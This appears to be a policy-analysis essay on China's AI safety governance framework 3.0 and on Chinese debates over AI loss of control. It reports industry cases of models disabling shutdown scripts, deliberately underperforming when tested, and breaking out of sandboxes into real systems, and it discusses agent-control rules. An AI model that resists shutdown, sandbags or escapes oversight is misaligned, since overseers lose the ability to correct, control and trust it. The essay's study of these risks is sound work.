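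In version 2.0, the drafters warned of a sudden leap in intelligence but did not say what would cause it. Recursive self-improvement would explain such a leap. The drafters now make the strong claim that this trend has already appeared, but they give no evidence for it in the preface.

The passage resembles a warning that Zheng Nanning, the Politburo's lecturer, gave at China's most prominent AI conference in July 2025, fourteen months before version 3.0. He warned about AI going beyond human forecasts and control, and the passage's pairing of the two is the closest match between version 3.0 and the words of a named expert. I wouldn't put much weight on the resemblance, because anyone who thought hard about self-improving machines might pair the same two ideas, and the drafters don't mention Zheng.

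The chapter on principles calls for active research into shared norms for dealing with AI's "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险), in the same sentence that makes promoting AI innovation the "first priority". The call for research is closer to the scientists' requests than most official language, but it commits China only to studying such norms, and the drafters don't define "catastrophic". Under the first principle, the drafters also promise timely measures against risks to "human survival and development", national security and the public.

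The clearest change is in the list of flaws in the models themselves. To complete a task, the drafters write, a model may break rules, obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get around safeguards. It may even deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A box then gives three examples, which the drafters attribute to reports from the industry:

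- Some models refused to stop when users told them to shut down, and kept working by changing or disabling the shutdown script.
- Some models noticed that they were in a test, then deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result.
- Some models exploited flaws in a test environment to improve their scores, broke out of it and intruded into real systems outside.

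Each example undermines a safeguard that Chinese officials had relied on. The one-click control in version 2.0 is of little use if the model can edit the script behind the button. Safety assessments are less reliable if a model behaves differently during them. A sandbox, an isolated environment for testing risky software, protects nobody if the model can leave it. Framework 3.0 acknowledges that such behaviour poses new challenges for operating, interrupting and testing AI.

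The third example is almost certainly about American models, although the drafters name no company. In July OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A United Nations scientific panel devoted its first thematic brief to this incident, a week after the framework was published. According to 青州广电's *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), the panel describes an agent that broke through its isolation, deceived its evaluators and tried to hide its cheating.

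### What is left of the power-seeking scenario

Framework 3.0 keeps at least part of the scenario from the earlier versions. The introduction to its chapter on risks warns that AI may "escape human control" (脱离人类控制). Like version 2.0, it classes this long-term danger as a derivative risk, together with AI's effects on society, the environment and ethics.

In both earlier versions, the scenario also included a system obtaining outside resources by itself. Version 3.0 instead lists that behaviour among the models' inherent flaws, next to false answers and weak safeguards. A company could look for this defect before releasing a model, but it could hardly do the same for a struggle between AI and humanity.

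The explanation has also improved. The earlier drafters described a system becoming self-aware and seeking power, but didn't explain why it would. In the new passage, the model breaks the rules to finish its task, and consciousness plays no role. This is much closer to Nick Bostrom's argument, which Gao's group left out in 2021, that almost any goal can give a system a reason to gather resources.

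The drafters apply the same reasoning to cyberattacks. They warn that an agent with a legitimate task might form an intention to attack, carry out the attack itself and, at worst, cause sudden large-scale incidents. They write that advanced models have repeatedly completed simulated multi-step attacks and got past the limits of test environments.

### The agent appendix

Version 3.0 gives agents their own category of application risk, with four parts: misused identities and permissions, faulty planning, tampered tools, and corrupted or stolen memory. It also adds an appendix on managing agents, which takes up nine of the 48 pages in the Chinese text.

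OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, compares the appendix to a system for managing staff. Each agent gets a unique identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person must approve its high-risk operations. An organisation that retires an agent must revoke its credentials and clear any processes still running.

If a hospital used an agent to pay its bills, the agent's identity would let an investigator see which agent made a payment. Limited permissions would let it read invoices but not medical records, and an accountant would approve large payments. The rule on retiring agents may matter most for loss of control, because nobody is in charge of a forgotten process that still has a valid password.

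These rules are sensible and should prevent many accidents. They work best on an agent that keeps to its assigned identity and permissions. The models in TC260's third example gained access that nobody had given them, so their developers would also have needed stronger isolation and better monitoring.

Version 3.0 also keeps the three-factor grading scheme. The scheme could still give a low grade to a model used only inside the laboratory, even though the models in the second and third examples misbehaved during tests. Version 3.0 does include separate safety guidelines for research and development, where rules for unreleased models would belong.

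### The fifth principle

Version 3.0 keeps the principle of "trustworthy application, preventing loss of control" that TC260 introduced a year earlier. Much of the text beneath it comes from older documents:

| Phrase in the fifth principle | Earlier use |
|---|---|
| Systems for technical monitoring, risk early warning and emergency response (技术监测、风险预警、应急响应) | Xi at the Politburo study session, April 2025: the same three terms in the same order |
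| Ensure that AI is always under human control (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下) | Xue Lan's committee, 2021, and Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023: identical |
| Prevent and govern prominent risks such as loss of control over agents' behaviour (智能体行为失控) | A concern of the May 2026 policy, though not necessarily in the same words |

The phrases were safe choices for the drafters, since Xi had used the first two himself. Combining those two makes both more specific. In April 2025 Xi called for monitoring, warning and response without naming a danger. Here the same measures appear under a heading about loss of control, in a paragraph that starts with agents. Xue's committee had put its clause on human control at the end of a list of users' rights. Five years later, human control is, at least on paper, the purpose of a national system of safeguards.

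### Xi's "intrinsic and derivative" risks

Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026. According to The Straits Times, he said the authorities should pay close attention to "intrinsic and derivative" risks, and that AI should "always remain under human control". He also used *shikong* (loss of control) for AI for the first time in the speech.

Xi's phrase "intrinsic and derivative" resembles the wording of TC260's framework. The framework has sorted risks into inherent (内生) and application risks since 2024, and version 2.0 added derivative (衍生) risks in September 2025, ten months before Xi's speech. His two terms match the inherent and derivative categories.

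The translations complicate the comparison. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance, gives Xi's terms as "internal" and "external". ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, referring on September 15 to "inherent and secondary risks". Those are the English headings in Framework 3.0, which uses both "secondary" and "derivative" for the third category. Guo cited the framework in the same statement, so he or his translators were probably working from it. Xi's speechwriters may well have used the same two Chinese words as the framework.

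If they did, I think the words more likely than not came from the framework. The pair is more distinctive than "early warning", and the CAC, which oversees the framework, would have been a natural agency to ask for material on AI risk. But the pair is less distinctive than "deep synthesis", and Chinese security specialists could have been sorting risks this way before TC260 did. In that case, the speechwriters and the committee might have had a common source.

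Technical staff had apparently supplied Xi with a way to classify risks, and they then used a slogan from his speech in their next edition, Framework 3.0. Loke summarises the speech in four points, the second of which is to improve risk awareness and keep AI safe and controllable. Two months later, the preface to Framework 3.0 gave "strengthening risk awareness and ensuring safety and controllability" as its guiding principle. The drafters also endorsed the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese-led body with 29 founding members that Xi had presented at the conference.

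Observers disagree about how much Xi's words meant. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst who attended the conference, calls the remarks on safety "groundbreaking" and reports that a leading AI safety researcher joked that they "could have been written by me". But Alvin Wang Graylin, who was also there, concluded that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to get far in Beijing. His contacts close to the regulators understood safety mainly as control over information.

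Framework 3.0 came out after Triolo and Graylin had formed their views, and it supports Triolo's view of what regulators are willing to write. Graylin may still be right about how regulators spend their time. Drafters can quickly add a box about shutdown scripts, while the CAC already has a large system for checking what chatbots write about politics.

### The drafters and the commentators

新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official release notice, names two of the organisations that worked on version 3.0 under the CAC's guidance: the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology support centre. It doesn't name CNCERT, which organised the writing of version 2.0, or TC260's new working group. OhmyNews counts 26 organisations, including universities and companies.

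央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reprints state television interviews about the framework with one staff member from each of the two bodies. Wang Zhiwei of the support centre wanted more regular testing for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and weak guardrails. Li Yangchun of the academy described a layered system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. Both were talking about routine compliance, and their published quotations do not mention models that resist shutdown.

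The most prominent outside commentator was Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), he explains that people used to project the real world onto the internet, but agents' online actions now affect the real world. He also expects regulators to use the non-binding framework as a benchmark. His university was already part of the discussion, as colleagues there had warned in the spring that AI's risks were becoming "systemic and extreme". But nothing suggests that Wen helped write the framework, and he may have been chosen to comment simply because he was well suited to television.

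Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue and Zeng appear in neither the release notice nor these interviews.

### Incidents, advisers and the security ministry

The incidents of 2026 help to explain some of the new wording, but the dates limit how much they can explain. Officials were already writing about loss of control in the May policy on agents, which came out before the attack on Hugging Face, when most people still thought of OpenClaw as the example of a dangerous agent. Xi's speech probably also came too early to be a response to the attack. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI dates the attack to July 11 to 13 and its discovery that its agents were probably responsible to July 20, three days after Xi spoke.

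Framework 3.0 is different because the third example in TC260's box very likely came from recent events. On September 1, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, said that frontier models bypassing sandboxes, getting around safety boundaries and attacking real production systems called for particular vigilance. The example, published two weeks later, describes almost the same sequence. By then, Anthropic had also disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests.

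Without them, the framework would probably still have had a chapter on agents, because TC260 had listed agent safety among its priorities in April. Foreign developers had been reporting models that deceived people or got around oversight since at least 2025, and those reports could account for the first two examples.

More cases have followed. 中評社's *AI接連“越界” 失控風險引發科技業警覺* reported on September 20 that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies during a security test in May. It guessed login details for sites it treated as part of the test, and stopped once it identified the companies as real. The news seems to have come too late to influence the framework, but the report states directly what Chinese readers were now hearing, that loss of control was no longer science fiction.

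Chinese models have had similar trouble. In August researchers reported that Kimi K3, made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had got around a testing sandbox. The Straits Times says the sandbox belonged to the British AI Security Institute, while *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) attributes the finding to an American firm, Frontier Security. Both may be right if the firm used the institute's software. Thorbecke also mentions a DeepSeek paper, co-written by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, which warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". Chinese regulators could therefore no longer assume that only foreign companies had this problem.

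Minister of State Security Chen Yixin raised a different concern on September 13, the day before the framework came out. He wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten China's critical information infrastructure. His article came too late to change the text, but his ministry had presumably held this view for some time. That view would fit the framework's passages on automated cyberattacks, which the preface mentions before self-improvement, and perhaps its listing of foreign export controls as a risk to the AI supply chain.

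It explains the passages on loss of control less well. A foreign government that used Mythos against a Chinese power grid would still control the model. Someone worried mainly about American hackers would have little reason to write about models that deliberately do badly on tests.

Writing those passages required people who follow AI safety research, and by 2026 such people were close to the committee. Zhou and Wei led its new working group. Zhang Ya-Qin had warned in a December 2025 lecture, published the following March, that deception by models was becoming more prominent and that agents would create unpredictable, cascading risks. Zeng spoke at a symposium on frontier AI safety that the World Internet Conference, which China hosts, held in Beijing on July 15. His remarks in Global Times' *Emerging risks, 'backdoor' incident point to necessity of fairer, inclusive AI* are about countries'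 unequal preparedness and the role of the United Nations, and neither closely resembles the new wording.

I think the incidents were a more immediate cause than expert advice. The drafters cite industry reports for their examples and don't mention any scholar's argument. Expert advice probably mattered earlier and less visibly, by giving TC260 a category for loss of control before there were many examples of it. An official who had never heard of loss of control might have classified the attack on Hugging Face as ordinary hacking.

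### A channel for reporting incidents

Agents that attack other countries' systems also gave Beijing and Washington a practical reason to talk. Thorbecke writes that when Xi met Trump in September, Xi repeated that AI must stay under human control. The two governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, although Chinese state media had just dismissed American calls to slow AI development as a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

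Thorbecke doubts that the channel will be enough. During the spy balloon crisis of 2023, the Pentagon called its Chinese counterparts on a crisis line and Beijing declined the call. She would rather companies and researchers warned each other directly, because governments use such a channel only after something has gone wrong. The channel also depends on someone knowing whose system is responsible. OpenAI took about a week to work that out in July, so even a government that wanted to warn the other side could have done so only after the attack was over.

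## Chinese experts and officials who give loss of control less weight

In November 2025, two months after TC260 made preventing loss of control a principle of AI governance, the industry ministry's think tank, CAICT, called loss of control over artificial general intelligence (AGI) a medium-to-low priority. CAICT tests models, helps write standards and collects companies' safety pledges, so officials have at least as much reason to listen to it as to Andrew Yao or Zeng Yi. Most people who give this kind of advice don't deny that AI could escape human control, but some think the danger is distant or mainly concerns American companies, and others think China would be in more danger if it fell behind.

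### How CAICT ranks AI risks

According to *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT's researchers ranked risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology involved is. The result is roughly four levels:

| Priority | Severity | Likelihood | Maturity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | Current systems already show the risk | None given |
| Medium | Relatively low | High | High | Chatbots leaking data in certain industries |
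| Medium-low | Very high | Low in the near term | Low | AGI that becomes self-aware or escapes control |
| Low | Limited reach | Not specified | Proof of concept | AI applications in emerging fields |

There is a good case for ranking risks this way. CAICT has a limited number of testers, and they can do much more about a danger they can measure than about AGI, which doesn't exist and so can't be tested. Alongside the ranking, CAICT published full results for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. It rated nine of them medium risk and two high risk. Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of their attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could have done real harm without any changes. Developers can start fixing these problems immediately.

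The method has a flaw, though. Its second and third variables count the same fact against AGI twice, because a danger that depends on immature technology is almost always unlikely in the near term. Severity, which can vary enormously, counts only once. Suppose a data leak is certain to happen this year and would inconvenience ten thousand people, while a loss of control has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing ten million. The expected toll from the loss of control is ten thousand deaths, but the method ranks it below the leak.

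Zeng gave officials very different advice in the same month. He and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led a report for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, with contributions from about 40 experts. The report warned of loss of control as AI approaches superintelligence and proposed international emergency protocols under which governments could suspend risky experiments and halt the use of a model. Countries would need years to negotiate such protocols, so a low near-term likelihood of loss of control is not much of a reason to wait. The CAC had at least heard this view, but according to the newsletter, the official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI.

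Some CAICT leaders don't seem to share its priorities. Four months before the November report, Wei Kai, who directs CAICT's AI institute, signed the Shanghai Consensus, which said that some existing systems could already undermine their creators' attempts to control them. That same month, CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, warned about AI and weapons of mass destruction, which the report doesn't cover. They may have spoken more freely at international meetings, or a different team may have written the report.

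The report did recommend long-term monitoring of loss of control and technical preparation for it, and CAICT added loss of control to its safety benchmark in February 2026. The ranking also looks dated now. In September 2026, TC260's drafters described an agent disabling its own shutdown script, which doesn't require AGI. CAICT could class that as a risk current systems already show, and if it judged the possible harm severe, the risk would rank at the top under its own method.

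### Gao Wen and the distance to AGI

Gao Wen told the World AI Conference in July 2024 that AGI was a distant possibility. Three years earlier, he had co-written the Peking University paper that predicted an intelligence explosion would end in catastrophe. These views are consistent because the paper's warning is about what happens once AI can design better AI, and that might take decades.

An official can reasonably hold back from regulating a technology that is still far off, because rules written before it exists may target the wrong features and still impose costs on the companies that follow them. Gao's opinion also carried unusual weight because he had lectured the Politburo and studied the danger himself.

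Zhang Ya-Qin largely agrees about the timing, but he worries about dangers that can arrive before AGI does. In his December 2025 lecture, summarised by AI Safety in China, he predicted that truly autonomous and adaptive AGI would take another 15 to 20 years and would need breakthroughs in physical and biological intelligence as well as in handling information. He said the threat of people misusing AI for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons had already risen from "low" to "medium", and he was also worried about deceptive models and cascading failures among agents.

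So the two men may disagree less about AGI than about how much depends on it. Gao's paper even gives a reason for starting early, since it recommends choosing an AGI's motives before the AGI becomes powerful. His remark also predates the reasoning models that led TC260's drafters to describe progress as "beyond expectation", and he may have shortened his estimate since.

### Eric Xu and the gap with American models

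Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, has doubted whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to face the "type of risk" that American companies increasingly debate. According to a Reuters report quoted by Thorbecke, he said that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged the need for balance. Huawei makes AI chips and would profit from a faster pace, but Xu's doubt may still be justified.

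Engineers do learn most about a hazard from systems that show it. Framework 3.0 is some evidence for Xu's view, since its most serious example of models escaping control almost certainly came from American companies. A country whose own models never misbehaved this way would have to learn from foreigners what to look for.

However, Chinese models have begun to misbehave. By August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got around a testing sandbox. *Red Lines*, an American report from June 2026, counted at least seven Chinese developers with "formidable capabilities" in areas such as coding and agentic tasks. The report was meant to warn of a Chinese threat to American security, and stressing how good the models are supports that warning. Thorbecke also cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who argues that China is closer to self-improving AI than many Westerners realise, partly because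 Chinese researchers describe the work in different terms.

Even if Xu is right about the gap, his remedy would have developers speed up until they experience the risks, which means facing them before they have safeguards. The scientists in Venice had proposed early-warning thresholds to avoid this. Late discovery would be worst with open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released.

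### "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security"

Xu's remark is a technical version of a Party saying that Chinese policy advisers often repeat: failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. The saying predates large language models but applies to them quite well. If China relied on foreign AI, it could lose access whenever Washington tightened its export controls. Its power grids and banks would also have to withstand attacks by models better than those its defenders had. Both problems would remain if only China slowed down, because American companies would continue.

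Minister of State Security Chen Yixin makes the defensive part of this argument. In his essay of September 13, 2026, he warned that AI in the hands of hostile forces could threaten China's political, institutional and ideological security as well as its critical infrastructure. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports that he also accused "certain nations", a reference to the United States, of using their lead in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere.

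Other officials connect safety with growth. In the preface to its January 2026 blue book on AI safety governance, the think tank CAICT describes a "development flywheel" (发展飞轮) in which innovation leads to new uses of AI, which lead to more innovation. It says the industry can grow well and sustainably only if a "safety core" (安全内核) is embedded in the flywheel. This argument gives companies a reason to fix their products but much less reason to stop developing a product altogether. Elmgren and colleagues concluded in 2025 that frontier safety came second to development and economic growth in both China's domestic and its international policy.

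This order of priorities seems less reckless if AI is basically manageable. According to CNA's edition of Reuters's September report, Chinese policymakers largely see AI as "a powerful but governable technology", while Americans debate whether it could threaten humanity. An official who considers AI governable can expect to correct mistakes along the way, as with earlier industries.

Scientists worried about loss of control dispute that expectation because a stronger Chinese model may protect the country from foreign hackers but could itself endanger China if its developers can't stop it. They also deny that China has to give up its position to make AI safe. The Venice group wanted governments to cooperate on safety separately from their rivalry over capabilities, and rules that bound American and Chinese developers equally would not put either at a disadvantage.

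Zhou Hui, the legal scholar who led work on one of the model AI laws, rejected the idea that China could develop AI first and regulate it later in a long essay described in *AI Safety in China #24*. Citing scientists' warnings about superintelligence, he proposed a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council suspend the development or use of particular high-risk systems, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. This would be a far stronger measure than anything in TC260's frameworks, and Zhou admits that China's legal scholars disagree about whether the country urgently needs a general AI law.

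### The reaction to American calls for a slowdown

The argument about development became a diplomatic one in September 2026. On the 12th Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay in which he called for a global slowdown in AI development and wrote that this would require cooperation with China. But he also warned, The Korea Times reports, that America and everyone else would be in "grave danger" if China took the lead. He wanted Washington to keep restricting sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them.

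The state-run Global Times replied the next day that the essay was "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and amounted to a Cold War playbook for AI. Other state media called the American appeals a coordinated effort to preserve US dominance. On Monday, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI.

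PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) quotes Guo himself as saying on Tuesday that AI's "incredible speed" made it more important to regulate the technology and to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". He added that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that the United Nations should have the main role.

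The two answers are more compatible than they first seem. On Monday a reporter asked Guo about Amodei's essay, while Tuesday's questions were about AI experts' fears more generally. A government can object to a slowdown that would protect its rival's lead and still want to keep AI under control. The Global Times also had a basis for its claim about containment, since Amodei openly argued for keeping the American advantage. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reported that even Chen, a critic of American AI companies, called for China to speed up work on a system for "preventing and managing AI security risks".

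Guo's answers are harder to reconcile with Framework 3.0 on the speed of AI development. Framework 3.0, published that same Monday, urged vigilance about whether the pace of AI progress might go beyond human control. If it did, better safeguards might not arrive in time, and slowing down would be the obvious alternative. In the quoted answers, Guo didn't say whether Beijing would accept a slowdown that bound both countries equally and came without chip restrictions. China's response to such an offer would show whether it objects to slowing down or only to Amodei's terms.

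President Trump had meanwhile called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Chinese editors thought the opposite, that a slowdown would keep America ahead. Either belief is enough to make a government refuse to slow down.

A more cynical explanation for Tuesday's statement is that Guo wanted China to look responsible nine days before Trump and Xi were due to meet. Thorbecke notes that Framework 3.0 was also published in English and was "clearly aimed" at Western readers. That motive may explain Guo's timing, but the concern about loss of control wasn't only for foreigners. In February, seven months before Amodei's essay, *AI Safety in China #25* reported that state media had referred to AI "loss of control" after a study session of the top leaders.

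### What the rules require

China's binding rules show more clearly what officials will require of companies, and the most developed ones still focus on content. The CAC's 2023 measures require providers to show that their models uphold core socialist values, avoid discrimination, respect people's rights and are adequately transparent and reliable. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chinese regulation as a whole mainly addresses harmful content and ordinary security problems, with little of it aimed at preventing catastrophes.

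This hasn't changed much in 2026. HRIC's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* cites research showing that Chinese technical standards for generative AI increasingly include political requirements. The title of a newsletter issue, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, indicates that regulators have also turned to companion chatbots. The same issue covers a report proposing eight standards for agents. The report focuses mainly on near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised tool use, but it also calls for limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

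Official testers have a similar focus. CAICT's researchers observed that foreign evaluations emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones look more at whether a model complies with domestic laws and values. When CAICT and the payments company Ant Group tested DeepSeek's R1, they found that 6% of its reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories and called this a "new type of content security risk". Ding (2026) describes that test in *ChinAI #351* and quotes an interview with the legal scholar Zhang Linghan, who says Chinese rules don't require regular red-teaming of frontier models (deliberate attempts to make them misbehave). She says the rules depend mainly on researchers' ethics and "timely reporting to the government".

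The CAC could fairly answer that it built its system for content before anyone knew how to test for loss of control. Zhang and colleagues see some promise in that system, because regulators already require assessments before release and could add dangerous capabilities to them. Regulators would first need good tests, and they would have to decide that the subject was worth companies' time.

### What companies promise and publish

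For now, frontier risks are addressed mostly through voluntary commitments. The seventeen companies that signed the industry alliance's commitments in December 2024 agreed to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards, including through red-teaming and alignment checks. The text closely follows commitments that developers from several countries had made at a summit in Seoul. The researcher Scott Singer called this "a surprising consensus" between leading Chinese and American developers. China Media Project was more wary, because the Party's desire for AI as a source of national strength limits what companies and scientists can do.

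The July 2025 update went a little further and asked companies to assess how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields". Five more companies signed it, but DeepSeek did not. Elmgren and colleagues found that by October 2025 no Chinese company that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. They also described compliance outside China as patchy.

Companies may test their models more than they publicly report. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack abilities without releasing the results. CAICT publishes scores but anonymises most of them, so customers can't tell which models failed. Shanghai AI Laboratory has been more open, publishing evaluations of Chinese and foreign models using testing software from the British AI Security Institute. Zhipu's and MiniMax's stock-market listing documents also give some idea of how the two companies describe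 safety.

Concordia AI tries to fill the gap from outside. It published its 2026 report on the state of AI safety in China on July 14 and launched a new version of its risk monitor five days later. The monitor covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, an earlier summary, reported that the monitor had tracked models from 15 leading developers worldwide, including DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that risks had risen sharply in all four areas over a year.

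Concordia AI reported more mixed results for the first quarter of 2026, with developers' safeguards against misuse improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI campaigns for attention to these dangers and chose the measures itself. Its findings also cover foreign developers as well as Chinese ones. Still, progress on misuse but not on loss of control is roughly what one would expect if developers everywhere shared CAICT's priorities.
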